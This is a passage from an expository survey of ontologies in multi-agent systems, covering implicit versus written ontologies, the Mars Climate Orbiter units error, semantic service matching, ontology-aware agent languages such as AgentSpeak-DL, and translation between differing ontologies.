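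Implicit ontologies also save time at the start of a project and make it easier to change course. Kendall Lister, Maia Hristozova and Leon Sterling, in a chapter of *Ontologies for Agents* (Tamma, Cranefield and colleagues, 2005), objected that in traditional ontology-based development the whole system has to wait for the ontology. They also discussed how the web overtook Gopher and WAIS, two earlier systems for finding information online, even though it lacked their built-in indexing and search. They attributed this largely to how easily anyone could learn to publish on the web. A standard that requires every publisher to define terms first might likewise be overtaken by something easier to use.

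The arguments for leaving the ontology in the developers' minds are hard to answer when one team builds every agent. If the team decides to send prices in cents instead of dollars, it can change the sending and receiving programs and release them together. A written ontology would be one more thing to update. In most of the early projects where Cranefield and colleagues thought an implicit agreement had been enough, one team built every agent. They added that those projects had other research goals, so few had seriously tested the agreement.

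Cranefield and colleagues also reported on a 2001 workshop about ontologies in agent systems, where Uschold had presented the scale. Their list of open questions began with how much of a domain's meaning developers need to encode explicitly and how much can stay implicit in the agents. The participants did not settle this question, but they agreed that realistic and useful agent systems would need shared ontologies. They expected these to begin as islands of shared terminology that might later be linked.

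### Four sellers and one buyer

Suppose a buyer agent needs ten printer cartridges and asks four sellers for a price. Each seller replies with a valid proposal whose content is a single number. The buyer's developer assumed that a price is in dollars, includes tax and covers one cartridge. In this example a euro is worth 1.15 dollars and the tax is 20 per cent.

| Seller | Reply | What the seller's developer assumed | Cost of ten, as the buyer calculates it | True cost of ten |
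|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | Dollars, with tax, per cartridge | $240 | $240 |
| B | 22 | Euros, with tax, per cartridge | $220 | $253 |
| C | 21 | Dollars, before tax, per cartridge | $210 | $252 |
| D | 200 | Dollars, with tax, per box of ten | $2,000 | $200 |

The buyer picks C and pays 52 dollars more than it would have paid D. It ranks the cheapest seller last, although all four messages arrived intact, had the right type and contained a positive whole number, as the buyer's program required.

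The three misunderstandings become apparent at different times. Seller C's invoice is for 252 dollars, so a buyer that compares the invoice with its own calculation will notice the tax before it pays. That comparison would not help with seller B if B's invoice were also a bare number. The invoice would read 220, as the buyer expected, and the difference would appear only when the bank took 253 dollars from the account.

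The mistake about boxes is harder still to detect. Suppose A, B and C have sold out, and the buyer's owner needs the cartridges badly enough to accept D's apparent price of 200 dollars each. The buyer orders a quantity of 10 and sets aside 2,000 dollars. Seller D counts in boxes, so it sends ten boxes and charges 2,000 dollars. The invoice and the bank statement both match the buyer's calculation, so nobody finds the mistake until a hundred cartridges arrive.

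The buyer's developer could add a rule that rejects any cartridge priced above 50 dollars. This would have prevented the order for ten boxes, but it would also have discarded the cheapest of the four offers without revealing why. The rule would not catch the errors of 15 and 20 per cent in B and C. These are no larger than ordinary price differences between shops, so no price limit could separate them from real bargains.

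Teaching material often shows messages with the same gap. In the lecture slides *Agents and Interaction* (Zatelli, 2014), one agent asks another for the price of IBM shares and gets a reply that gives only the number 150, with no currency. A FIPA message on a later slide also gives a product's price as 150 without a currency. The reply about IBM also misspells `price` as `prive`. A program that checks messages against a list of permitted words would reject the misspelling but accept the corrected message, even though the currency is still missing.

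### When the developer leaves

So far the four developers have known what they meant. But people change jobs, and an assumption such as "prices include tax" may not appear anywhere in the code. Seller A's program treats the price as the full charge, so it has no line that deals with tax. A new programmer who reads it cannot tell whether the previous one decided that prices include tax or simply forgot about tax. If the new programmer assumes the omission is a mistake and adds 20 per cent to every invoice, seller A becomes like seller C, and its old customers pay more than they agreed to.

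Tests may not catch the change. The new programmer will update the seller's tests to match the new code, so they will pass. The buyer's tests will pass too, because they use sample invoices from before the change. Each program still matches its own team's idea of a price, so only a test that runs both programs together would fail.

A developer who wants to connect a fifth seller has to work out the rules from outside. Old invoices help only partly, because they can be ambiguous. If the price and the charge are both 100, prices might include tax, or the customer might have been exempt. An order for one item doesn't show how the seller treats quantities. The new developer can also email the other developers, if they are still there and remember the rules.

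### Mars Climate Orbiter

In September 1999, NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because of a mismatch of this kind between two programs, although they were ordinary ground software exchanging a file, not agents exchanging messages. The spacecraft regularly fired small thrusters to slow the flywheels that controlled its orientation, and each firing also pushed it slightly off course. One program calculated the size of each push and wrote it to a file. The navigation software at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) read the file and updated its estimate of the trajectory.

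According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the file gave the pushes in pound-seconds, but the navigation software treated them as newton-seconds. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators underestimated every push by a factor of 4.45. They planned for the orbiter to pass 226 kilometres above Mars at its closest. It came in at about 57 kilometres, below the survivable minimum of 80.

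The orbiter project's software interface specification required newton-seconds for this file, although people often cite the case as a warning against unwritten assumptions. The board found that the programmers had not followed the specification and that the project had not used it properly in testing. On Uschold's scale, the specification was an informal definition that a programmer had to build into the code, and that step failed. The spacecraft's onboard software made the same calculation in the correct units.

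The project did find errors in the form of the file. For the first four months of the flight, the navigators could not use it because of multiple format errors and faulty data on the spacecraft's orientation. They relied instead on emails from the contractor to learn when a firing was taking place. Engineers repaired the format, and the navigators began using the file in April 1999. Within a week they could see that its numbers were too small to explain the spacecraft's motion. They didn't find out why until after the loss, partly because the thrusters pushed mainly at right angles to the line of sight from Earth, and tracking could not directly measure the effect in that direction.

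Other assumptions were lost when staff or plans changed. One navigation team worked on the orbiter during development, and another flew it. The second team joined shortly before launch, took no part in testing the ground software, and assumed that the spacecraft was much like an earlier one, Mars Global Surveyor. Engineers had planned to turn the orbiter over once a day so that the pressure of sunlight on its lopsided solar panel would cancel out. They later dropped the daily turn without telling the navigators. As a result, the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected, and every firing added to the error.

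A NASA safety message about the accident (2009) blamed the checking process for failing to confirm that the software met its requirements. In a press release ten years earlier, reprinted in SpaceRef's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, an official had similarly said that "the problem here was not the error" but the failure of NASA's systems engineering and checks to detect it.

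A machine-readable definition of the file might have helped if the program that calculated each push had also attached the unit it had worked in, because the navigation software could then have converted the number. But if a programmer had typed "newton-seconds" into the file's header because the specification called for it, the header would have been wrong, and any program that checked it against the specification would have passed it. Comparing the numbers with something outside the file would have been a more dependable check. The spacecraft routinely calculated its own changes of velocity during these firings and sent them to Earth, but the navigators did not learn this until long after launch. The board thought an early comparison of those figures with the tracking data might have uncovered the problem.

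The accident is therefore weak support for the view that developers only need to write their ontology down, because this one had been written down and both teams were supposed to follow it. In Gruber's terms, the program that wrote the file was not committed to the ontology, since its output did not fit the definition. Writing an ontology down doesn't ensure that programs commit to it, so somebody has to test whether they do.

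### Working out the meanings afterwards

Many data sources have no written ontology and probably never will. A developer who wants to combine them can write an ontology for each source and then match the ontologies. For three online bookshops, this means describing three sets of data and constructing the mappings between them, then doing more work whenever a fourth shop opens or one of the three changes its format. Lister, Hristozova and Sterling thought this too laborious for ordinary purposes and tried instead to recover the correspondences from the data.

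One of their prototypes, CASA, searched classified advertisements. It kept separate stores of knowledge for web pages in general, for a subject such as rented housing, and for the layout of a particular site. When a site changed its layout, only the knowledge about that site went out of date. One version of CASA also learned the names of suburbs and the going rates for property, so that it could interpret a word like "cheap".

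A second program, AReXS, used no knowledge of any subject area. It compared the fields in two collections of records and scored how similar their names and contents were, character by character. For example, if one university's SUBJECT field contains "Introductory Programming" and another's UNIT field contains "Introduction to Programming", the two fields probably mean the same thing.

Lister and colleagues tested AReXS on 500 advertisements for used cars, 100 from each of five websites. These are some of the scores, where 1 would be a perfect match:

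| Field on one site | Field on another | Score | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| description | make and model | 0.99996 | Roughly |
| year | yr | 0.99965 | Yes |
| price | price | 0.99962 | Apparently |
| price | kilometres driven | 0.81160 | No |
| colour | colour | 0.71911 | Yes |
| body type | make and model | 0.41018 | In part |

Lister and colleagues suggested accepting matches that score 0.9 or more. This threshold excludes the mistaken match between price and kilometres, but it also excludes the obvious match between two fields called "colour". Any threshold low enough to accept the colour match would also accept the mistaken one. They suspected that price and kilometres would have scored even higher without the dollar sign, because both fields otherwise consist of digits and have similar lengths.

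The good scores also depended partly on human judgement. The algorithm originally gave a pair of price fields a score of just 0.078, because it reduced the score of fields whose contents were too alike. The researchers removed that feature, and the results came closer to what they expected from reading the advertisements. They had also written a separate program to extract the records from each website, and some of the sites had changed their design by the time the chapter went to print.

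AReXS can identify which column holds the prices, but not what a price covers. Suppose one site lists a car at $9,990 before tax and another lists it at $11,988 including 20 per cent tax. As strings of characters, the two prices look alike, so the fields would match almost perfectly and an agent would recommend the first site. A program could do better if it matched many cars across the two sites and detected that one price was always 1.2 times the other. To do this, it would have to compare amounts instead of characters.

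Lister and colleagues meant their method for people who search casually, do not need great accuracy, and can correct a bad match on the screen. They did not claim that it suited every purpose. A follow-up, *Reconciling ontological differences by assistant agents* (Lister, Sterling and Taveter, 2006), describes an agent designed around the method to assist a human user. Uschold's shopping agents did well in much the same setting.

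### When the balance tips

A rough calculation shows how the number of teams affects whether writing an ontology down saves time. Suppose any two teams need half a day to agree on their terms in conversation. With *n* teams there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so an unwritten ontology takes *n*(*n* − 1)/4 days. A written one takes *w* days to produce, plus one day for each team to read it and test its program against it, or *w* + *n* days in all. If *w* is 10, two teams need half a day for the unwritten ontology and 12 days for the written one. The written one starts to save time with ten teams, when it takes 20 days instead of 22.5. If *w* is 50, about the median in the ONTOCOM sample, it starts to save time only with seventeen teams.

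The half-day and the single day are invented figures, and real teams would not all need to talk to each other. Still, the calculation suggests why small groups rarely write an ontology and why this is usually sensible. It also leaves out two problems that grow with time. Teams have to repeat their conversations whenever somebody leaves, and they have to deal with the consequences of every misunderstanding that the conversations failed to prevent.

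The second of these drawbacks can outweigh the rest even when there are only two teams. The orbiter's navigators and the engineers who supplied the file worked on one project with one specification. Their situation was dangerous because the wrong numbers looked acceptable, no person saw the result in time, and nobody could undo it. A shopping agent that shows a traveller a wrong fare is much less dangerous, even though its developer knows far less about the airline than the two teams knew about each other.

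The question that Cranefield and colleagues left open is better decided term by term than once for a whole domain. The book traders can leave "title" undefined, because a buyer who receives the wrong book will notice and can send it back. "Price" should have a written rule on currency, tax and sale unit as soon as an agent can spend money without asking. Both programs should also have to pass a test, for instance that an order for ten cartridges at 21 dollars before tax produces ten cartridges and a charge of 252 dollars. Such a test takes a few minutes to write, and the buyer and seller C would have failed it before any money changed hands.

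## What can agents do with an ontology that is written down?

People can read a written ontology as documentation. If it is also machine-readable, a program called a reasoner can draw conclusions from it that nobody wrote down. Most of these conclusions depend on *subsumption*, the relation between a broader class and a narrower one. Class *D* subsumes class *C*, written *C* ⊑ *D*, if everything that could be a *C* must also be a *D*. The reasoner works out such relations, including ones that follow only from several definitions together.

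### Answering a question about citrus

FIPA gave the example of a farmer whose citrus trees are sick. The farmer's agent asks a picture agent for images of diseased citrus, and its request refers to a farming ontology. The picture agent indexes its images by their captions. The exchange continues as follows:

1. The picture agent looks for "citrus" in its captions and finds nothing.
2. It asks the Ontology Agent which kinds of citrus the farming ontology contains.
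3. The Ontology Agent replies with oranges and lemons.
4. The picture agent finds images of diseased oranges and diseased lemons and sends them.

The farmer can then pick out the image that looks like the sick trees and ask for a diagnosis and a cure.

The substitution works in only one direction. A diseased lemon is a diseased citrus fruit, so a picture of one satisfies the request, but a picture of an orange would not satisfy a request for lemons.

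FIPA's picture agent consults the ontology only after its own search has failed. If a single caption had contained "citrus", the agent would presumably have sent that one image and never looked for lemons. Looking up the narrower classes before every search would be safer. Even then, the answer can only be as complete as the ontology. If it leaves out grapefruit, the farmer never sees the pictures of diseased grapefruit, and neither agent has any sign that they are missing.

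### Finding a partner

An agent that needs a service must first find a provider, which may describe the service in different words. In 2002, UDDI, a registry for web services, allowed only keyword searches. A program looking for a company that sells sedans would miss one that advertised cars. *Semantic Matching of Web Services Capabilities* (Paolucci, Kawamura and colleagues, 2002) described an addition to the registry that compared classes in an ontology instead of keywords.

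Providers advertise the inputs their service needs and the outputs it produces, and the requester describes the service it wants in the same form. An advert matches if it offers every output the requester wants and the requester can supply every input it needs. For each output, the program compares the advertised class with the requested one and assigns one of four degrees:

- **Exact:** the two classes are the same, or the advertised class is directly above the requested one.
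- **Plug-in:** the advertised class is further above the requested one.
- **Subsumes:** the advertised class is below the requested one.
- **Fail:** neither class is above the other.

An advert is only as good as its worst output. The program ranks adverts by their outputs and uses the inputs to break ties.

In the example ontology, vehicles include buses and cars, and cars include sedans, station wagons and SUVs. The table ranks four adverts against a request for a sedan. "Hybrid sedan" is an extra class, added here to illustrate the third degree.

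| Advertised class | Degree | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Car | Exact | Directly above sedan |
| Vehicle | Plug-in | Two levels above sedan, so the seller may not have any |
| Hybrid sedan | Subsumes | Covers only some of the sedans the requester might want |
| Bus | Fail | Neither above nor below sedan |

A keyword search for "sedan" would have found only the third advert.

Paolucci and colleagues count an advert for cars as an exact match for a request for a sedan, because they assume that a provider who advertises cars is committed to offering every type directly below that class. A provider with only station wagons should advertise station wagons. But this makes the result depend on how finely the hierarchy is divided. If a class "passenger car" came between car and sedan, the same advert would drop to a plug-in match, even with the seller's stock unchanged. Skoutas, Simitsis and Sellis describe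 a stricter scale, which requires equivalent classes for an exact match and has a separate degree for classes that only intersect.

Providers might also exaggerate what they offer to appear in more searches. Paolucci and colleagues expected the ranking to make this less effective, but it only partly does. A company that advertises "thing", the class at the top of the hierarchy, is a plug-in match for a request for a sedan and ranks above a company that honestly advertises hybrid sedans. The requester can set a minimum degree of match, but if it accepts only exact matches, it excludes both companies.

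The program compares only inputs and outputs, although the adverts can also describe a service's effects. A company that rents out cars at a given price could therefore match as well as one that sells them. If the class "price" doesn't cover tax, a match also wouldn't show that two companies treat tax differently. The paper works through one example but doesn't measure how often the method finds the right provider.

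Once agents have found each other, they may have to negotiate, and an ontology can describe how. In the collection edited by Tamma and colleagues, Stephen Cranefield, Martin Purvis, Mariusz Nowostawski and Peter Hwang pointed out that the usual descriptions of auctions and similar protocols give the order of the messages but only name steps such as evaluating a bid, without defining them. They proposed defining these steps in an ontology. A developer could then link each step to an agent's code once, and the agent could take part in any protocol that used the same definitions.

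*An Ontology to support automated negotiation* (Fernandez and Ito, 2017) applies a similar idea to traffic lights. Cars approaching a junction look up the possible settings of the lights in an ontology and vote for one. In simulations with 300 cars, 80 per cent arrived an average of 152 seconds sooner than they did without voting, and 6 per cent arrived later. This is evidence that voting helps, but not that the ontology does, because cars with the same rules in their code should have saved the same amount of time.

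### Choosing a plan

An agent can also use an ontology to decide what to do. Many researchers build agents on the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, in which an agent has beliefs about the world, goals, and plans it has committed to. AgentSpeak is a programming language for such agents, in which each plan has a triggering event, a condition and a list of steps. When an event occurs, the agent looks for a plan whose trigger has the same name and whose condition holds.

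Moreira, Vieira and colleagues, in *Agent-Oriented Programming with Underlying Ontological Reasoning*, designed a version called AgentSpeak-DL, in which the agent's beliefs include definitions of classes. (DL stands for description logic, the family of logics behind the web ontology language OWL.) Their example is an agent that runs a meeting room. In simplified form, two of its plans are:

```
when an invitedSpeaker P arrives, if P is late:
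    apologise to the audience, then announce P

when a presenter P arrives, if P is not late:
    announce P
```

The ontology defines a presenter as anyone who is an invited speaker or a paper presenter:

presenter ≡ invitedSpeaker ⊔ paperPresenter

Suppose a sensor reports the arrival of John, an invited speaker who is on time. An ordinary AgentSpeak agent considers only the first plan, because it is the only one whose trigger has the name `invitedSpeaker`. That plan's condition fails because John is not late. The agent has no other plan for the event, so it discards the event and nobody announces John. An AgentSpeak-DL agent infers invitedSpeaker ⊑ presenter from the definition, so it also considers the second plan, whose condition holds, and announces him.

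In general, a plan for class *D* is relevant to an event about class *C* if the ontology implies *C* ⊑ *D*, the plan's triggering event is of the same type as the actual event (the arrival of a new belief, for example), and the arguments of the two events match. If several plans apply, the programmer can tell the agent to prefer the most specific. The agent then uses the general plan only when the specific one cannot run, for instance because it involves alerting a session chair who is absent.

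In AgentSpeak-DL, the condition "not late" holds only if the agent can infer that John is not late. A lack of information about lateness is not enough. If the sensors recorded only late arrivals, the agent would not announce John even if he were on time.

The same definitions help an agent answer queries and check new beliefs. If the agent believes that John is an invited speaker and Mary a paper presenter, a query for presenters returns both, even though the agent has no explicit belief that either is a presenter. If the ontology implies that nobody can be both the session chair and the winner of the best paper award, an agent that believes Mary is the chair will not add the belief that she won the award. Moreira and colleagues left open what the agent should do next.

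Plans for broad classes save work, but they also allow a change to the ontology to change what an agent does. Suppose the plan for presenters also included showing them to the podium. If somebody later added "remote speaker" to the ontology as a kind of presenter, the agent would try to show remote speakers to the podium, although nobody had edited its plans. Whoever writes a plan for a class therefore has to consider kinds of member that might be added later.

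AgentSpeak-DL was a theoretical design, which Thomas Klapiscak and Rafael Bordini implemented in JASDL, an extension of Jason, the main interpreter for AgentSpeak. In JASDL, a label on a belief identifies the OWL ontology that defines its terms, so programmers can mix labelled beliefs with ordinary ones. If a new belief would make an ontology inconsistent, JASDL restores the ontology's previous state.

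### Borrowing a plan

An agent with no suitable plan might ask another agent for one. In *CooL-AgentSpeak*, Mascardi, Ancona and colleagues give the example of a digital butler that has to look after an invitee and does not know how. A more experienced butler has a plan for visitors. If the two share an ontology in which every invitee is a visitor, subsumption is enough to find the plan. If the second butler's plan is for guests, a term from a different ontology, a program must first work out that "guest" corresponds to "invitee".

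CooL-AgentSpeak extends AgentSpeak-DL to handle both cases. In a second example, Alice's agent has to cook short pasta but has no plan for it. Barbara's agent has a plan for pasta, written in terms from other ontologies. A matching service compares the ontologies and pairs "short pasta" with "pasta", with a confidence of 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also pairs the two agents' terms for cooking time, with a confidence of 0.8. Barbara's agent replaces its own terms with Alice's and sends the plan. Alice's agent then takes the penne, reads the cooking time off the packet and cooks 50 grams for eight minutes.

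The service normally accepts only matches above 0.9, which would have excluded both pairs, so the example depends on a lower threshold. The example also treats short pasta and pasta as equivalent, when one is a kind of the other. This is harmless here because a plan for all pasta should work for penne. If the match were used in the other direction, an agent might boil lasagne sheets according to a plan for penne. The two agents also still share a standard set of basic actions, which Mascardi and colleagues assume the manufacturers of kitchen robots have agreed on.

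They tested the language on three pairs of ontologies. Matching two large medical ontologies, with about 3,700 and 6,500 named classes, took over five hours with one method and under four minutes with another. But half of the faster method's matches were wrong, compared with 12 per cent of the slower one's. On the other two pairs, the faster method was also more accurate. Agents could store the matches and reuse them, and then took 48 to 122 milliseconds on average to obtain a plan. The researchers chose goals that required plans the matching could find, so these figures show that the mechanism works and how fast it is, but not how often agents would benefit from it.

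In an earlier paper, also called *CooL-AgentSpeak*, Mascardi, Ancona and colleagues warned about wrong matches. An agent that wants to put money in a safe place might borrow a plan for going to the nearest bank, then another that results in it leaving the money beside a river. They suggested marking some events as sensitive, so that agents would not use matching or borrowed plans to handle them.

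### A travel agency in OWL

Ian Dickinson and Michael Wooldridge tried several of these uses together. Their chapter in the collection edited by Tamma and colleagues describes how agents on their BDI platform, Nuin, would book trips for clients of a New York travel agency. They had not finished the system, so the chapter reports design problems but no measurements.

An agent can use the ontology to narrow a search. If a client wants to travel from Madrid to Washington and the agent asks every carrier for routes from Madrid, it will receive flights to everywhere and trains to France and Portugal. It can instead use the geographical part of the ontology to first ask which carriers offer a single journey to the eastern United States, and then send detailed questions only to those.

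Dickinson and Wooldridge also tried representing the client's wishes as a class. "A trip to Paris" is the class of all trips whose destination is Paris, and the agent narrows the class as it learns more. A reasoner can then test whether a proposed trip belongs to the class. It can also detect when the client's demands contradict each other, because no trip could then belong to the class.

This worked less well than it sounds, because OWL makes an *open-world assumption*, under which anything not stated may still be true. A proposal that omits its destination does not conflict with the wish to visit Paris, since the destination might be Paris. For the same reason, a reasoner cannot conclude from a list of four stars that a hotel has exactly four, because another source might list a fifth. A database query would treat missing information as false, which is usually what a travel agent needs.

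Several other things were difficult:

- OWL had no means of expressing that a client wants to leave sometime in July.
- A travel agent can treat the Airbus A320 as a single thing, a type of aircraft. A maintenance agent needs it to be a class whose members are individual planes. Dickinson and Wooldridge found a way to reconcile the two but were unsure that it was worth the complexity.
- The agent can record that a client prefers five-star hotels to four-star ones and four-star to three-star ones, and infer the preference for five stars over three. But there was no standard way to record a preference for the beach that applies only in summer.

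Even simple definitions are easy to get wrong. Dickinson and Wooldridge wanted a program to infer that any hotel with a five-star rating is a five-star hotel. Their published definition states the converse, that every five-star hotel has a five-star rating, so a program cannot use it to infer a hotel's class from its rating.

Dickinson and Wooldridge also found FIPA's ontology parameter of little help. The parameter was meant to name one ontology, but a message on the web is likely to combine terms from several. If each term is a web address, the term itself identifies the ontology it comes from. For the exercise, they assumed that all the agents shared one ontology, but noted that no realistic application could rely on this.

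### The price of inference

The more a language can express, the longer a reasoner may take. In a plain hierarchy of classes, a program can check whether a sedan is a vehicle by following the links upwards from "sedan", in at most as many steps as there are links. Definitions that contain "or" and "not" are harder to reason about. To prove that *C* ⊑ *D*, a reasoner typically tries to describe something that is a *C* and not a *D*, and accepts the relation if every attempt ends in a contradiction. Each "or" gives it alternatives to try. *n* independent choices between two alternatives can produce 2^*n* combinations, which is more than a million for twenty choices. Good reasoners avoid most of these combinations, but nobody can guarantee this for every ontology.

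The first version of OWL therefore had three variants. OWL Lite is the least expressive and the easiest to process. OWL DL is more expressive, but a reasoner is still guaranteed to reach an answer eventually. OWL Full has the fewest restrictions, and no reasoner can draw every valid conclusion from it. An ontology can easily end up in OWL Full by accident. For example, Dickinson and Wooldridge recorded a preference for the class of non-smoking rooms over the class of smoking rooms. This treated classes as individual things, which OWL DL did not allow.

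The delay matters more for an agent than for someone editing an ontology, because the agent has to reason while events are arriving. It can work out the class hierarchy once and store it, as long as the definitions stay the same. But its beliefs change all the time, and each new belief requires another consistency check. Moreira and colleagues acknowledged the extra computation but didn't study it. Mascardi and colleagues, one of whom helped develop JASDL, called its consistency checks "already rather heavy" for a practical interpreter, and thought that checks across many ontologies would probably be impossible in practice.

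A simpler language is often enough. The definition of a presenter contains an "or", but the agent could announce John using only the statement that every invited speaker is a presenter. Without the "or", however, it could not infer that Mary was presenting a paper from knowing that she was a presenter and not an invited speaker. The citrus query and the ranking of car sellers also need only a hierarchy. Fuzitaki, Moreira and Vieira later designed an agent language around DL-Lite, a description logic restricted so that reasoning stays fast. For most of the uses described here, that seems a better choice than a language that can express everything.

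### From ontology to code

Developers can avoid reasoning at run time if they use the ontology while they build the system. *Model-driven engineering of multi-agent systems based on ontologies* (Freitas, Bordini and Vieira, 2017) applies this approach to JaCaMo, a platform on which programmers write the agents in one language, their environment in a second and the rules of their organisation in a third. An error in one part can cause problems in the others, and the design and the code tend to diverge. The paper presents an ontology that covers all three parts. A developer uses it to describe the planned system, a reasoner can check the description, and a tool generates code for each part.

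The open-world assumption limits what a reasoner can find in such a design. A reasoner can detect that a design uses one name for both an agent and a piece of the environment, if the ontology rules out anything being both. But if the design requires every seller to have a plan for quoting prices, and one seller has none, the reasoner will infer that the plan exists but isn't recorded. To find the gap, a developer needs a check that treats missing information as an error.

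Other methods use the ontology to define messages. In MaSE (Multiagent Systems Engineering), a method for designing agent systems, developers can use the classes of an ontology as types for the parameters that agents exchange in conversations. Cranefield, Jin Pan and Purvis, in another chapter of the collection edited by Tamma and colleagues, generated Java classes for messages from an ontology of travel bookings. Java then catches some type errors before any message leaves the agent, whereas JADE compares messages with its schemas when the program runs. However, this approach makes the code longer. A query about a trip from Dunedin to Melbourne took about thirty lines, and Cranefield and his colleagues admitted that writing it as text would have been less trouble.

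They also noticed that rules about the world don't work well as rules for messages. An ontology may state that every person has exactly two parents, but a message about a person need not mention either of them. Their generator therefore produces separate classes for describing a thing and for asserting facts about it.

The distinction matters again for agents that run on language models. Such an agent acts by calling tools, and each tool has a definition with a name, a description in plain English and a schema that limits the parameters. A developer can generate these definitions from an ontology. From the four axioms about prices in the cartridge example, a program might produce this tool for a seller:

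```
{
  "name": "send_quote",
  "description": "Quote the price of one sale unit, tax included.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "amount":    {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1,
                    "description": "In cents"},
      "currency":  {"type": "string", "enum": ["USD", "EUR"]},
      "sale_unit": {"type": "string", "enum": ["piece", "box"]}
    },
    "required": ["amount", "currency", "sale_unit"]
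  }
}
```

The axiom that every price has a currency has become a rule that every quotation must state one. The buyer needs that rule for prices, but it would be a mistake to turn the axiom that every person has parents into a rule that every record of a person must name them. The seller who quoted in euros would have to say so, and the seller who sold boxes would have to choose "box" as the unit. The buyer would still need to find out how many cartridges a box holds.

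The other two axioms, that the amount is in cents and that it includes tax, remain only as English text, which the model may or may not follow. If the seller who left out tax sent 2100 for a cartridge at 21 dollars before tax, the quotation would pass every check in the schema, so the developer would still need to test the final charge. A tool definition is also a copy, so when somebody changes the ontology, each agent keeps using its old definition until its developer generates a new one.

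Research on ontologies for these systems is at an early stage. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (Feng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems in which graphs organise the work of many language-model agents. It presents ontology engineering, including shared semantics, as a future direction and lists ontology construction by language models as an open challenge.

### Who has to hold the ontology

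Some of these uses ask much more of the other agents than others do.

| Use | Who consults the ontology | What the other agents must do |
|---|---|---|
| Citrus query | The picture agent, through the Ontology Agent | Use "citrus" as the ontology does |
| Finding a partner | The registry | Describe every advert and request in the ontology's classes |
| Negotiating by published rules | Every participant | Follow the same definitions |
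| Choosing a plan after a sensor reading | The agent itself | Nothing |
| Choosing a plan after a message | The agent itself | Use the terms in the message as the agent does |
| Borrowing a plan across ontologies | The matching service | Share the basic actions |
| Generating code or tools | The developer's software | Use compatible versions of the generated messages |

The meeting-room agent could announce John even if no other agent used the class "presenter", because a sensor reported his arrival and the agent's developer had decided what the report meant. If another agent had reported his arrival instead, the two agents would have needed to agree on who counts as an invited speaker. A developer can tell whether a use requires a shared ontology by checking whether the agent's conclusion depends on a term that someone else chose.

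Agents can share an ontology without each holding a copy, as Gruber's account of commitment allows. Freitas, Panisson and colleagues built a layer through which agents on different platforms can store and query the same OWL ontologies. An agent that only sends requests needs no reasoner and no ontology file, as long as its developer uses the terms correctly.

The private uses are also easier to introduce. A developer who adds class definitions to one agent can benefit from them the same day, whatever other developers do. A registry that matches services by class is of little use until many providers have described their services in its terms, so those providers have to do the work before they gain much from it.

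## What can agents do when their ontologies differ?

A registry of services needs agreement on terms, which is hard to reach and maintain, so researchers have looked for ways for agents to exchange information while keeping different ontologies. All of their methods require the agents to share something at the start, though often much less than a full ontology.

### Why one ontology for everyone is hard to impose

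Developers divide a large task among several agents so that each can specialise, and a specialist needs its own concepts. In *Optimal communication vocabularies and heterogeneous ontologies*, Van Diggelen, Beun and colleagues give the example of a camper-rental agent whose ontology contains only three kinds of camper. It has no use for a phone dealer's distinction between green and yellow phones. On this view, agents would have different ontologies even if their developers were willing to agree on one.

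Some organisations also make their categories different on purpose. The news service Moreover sorted its articles into more than 300 feeds, 20 of them for sports, while Reuters had a single sports feed. In *Ontology negotiation in heterogeneous multi-agent systems*, Van Diggelen, Beun and colleagues (2007) thought that attempts to standardise such categories would almost certainly fail, because publishers use them to stand out from competitors.

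Marian Nodine and Jerry Fowler had to build a common ontology for organisations that wanted one. Their chapter in the collection edited by Tamma and colleagues describes EDEN, a system through which American and European agencies shared data about hazardous waste. The ontology had only about two dozen concepts, but the agencies disagreed over the word "site". The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used it for what the Department of Defense (DoD) called a "facility", while the DoD used it for a single location within a facility, which the EPA called an "operable unit". The developers first tried to show each agency its preferred word for each concept, but eventually had to avoid "site" in the ontology and invent the term "eden site".

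A larger ontology causes other problems. Its designers want to cover a whole domain, but each application needs only part of it, so everyone has to accept distinctions that few of them use. Some of EDEN's users asked for the terms of GEMET, a multilingual environmental thesaurus. The developers added them and then had to adapt every agent, and users who had never worked with GEMET had to learn its terms. People were also confused by terms in the ontology for which no agent had data.

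An ontology improves through use, but it also becomes harder to correct as more people use it. Nodine and Fowler estimated that if *n* applications use an ontology and each has *m* users, one change can require changes to *n* programs and affect *mn* people. With 50 applications and 20 users each, that is 50 programs and 1,000 people. The first revision of EDEN's ontology was easy because the system had only three small database fragments and one view for users. The next was harder simply because more agents depended on the ontology.

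General terms are also easier to agree on than specific ones. Cochrane, Case and colleagues (2005), in *Knowledge Sharing Between Design and Manufacture*, wanted agents from different companies in a supply chain to work out together how to manufacture a product. The Process Specification Language, an existing ontology, gave them general terms for the order, duration and resources of any process. A larger one, the Suggested Upper Ontology, had a term for "cutting" but none for drilling a hole or casting a cylinder. Cochrane and colleagues thought an ontology with every such term would be too cumbersome to use. But when each company adds its own specific terms, synonyms and conflicts return, and the companies need direct translations for everything outside the shared part.

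### Pair by pair or through a hub

If every agent has its own ontology, developers can translate directly between each pair or through a common ontology, which serves as a hub as KIF does for representation languages. As with those languages, *n* ontologies require *n*(*n* − 1) one-way translators for direct translation and 2*n* with a hub.

| Agents | Direct translators | Translators through a hub | Added for one more agent, direct | Added for one more agent, hub |
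|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 50 | 2,450 | 100 | 100 | 2 |

The figures for direct translation assume that every agent talks to every other. If each of the fifty agents talks to only three others, direct translation takes 150 translators. If each talks to two, it takes 100, the same as the hub. A hub therefore saves little work in a supply chain where most companies deal with a couple of neighbours, but it saves a great deal in an open market.

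EDEN was a working system that used a shared ontology as a hub. An agent on the user's side translated each query into the EDEN ontology, and agents attached to the databases translated it into local terms. The results came back the same way. A separate agent converted values between each database's conventions and EDEN's. This conversion made typical queries about 30 per cent slower, but a search for contaminated soil no longer missed the database that recorded soil as "S".

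Translating through a hub ontology can lose a distinction that both the source and the target make. If two databases separate topsoil from subsoil but the hub has only "soil", a query for topsoil reaches the second database as a query for soil. Translating directly between the two databases would have kept the distinction.

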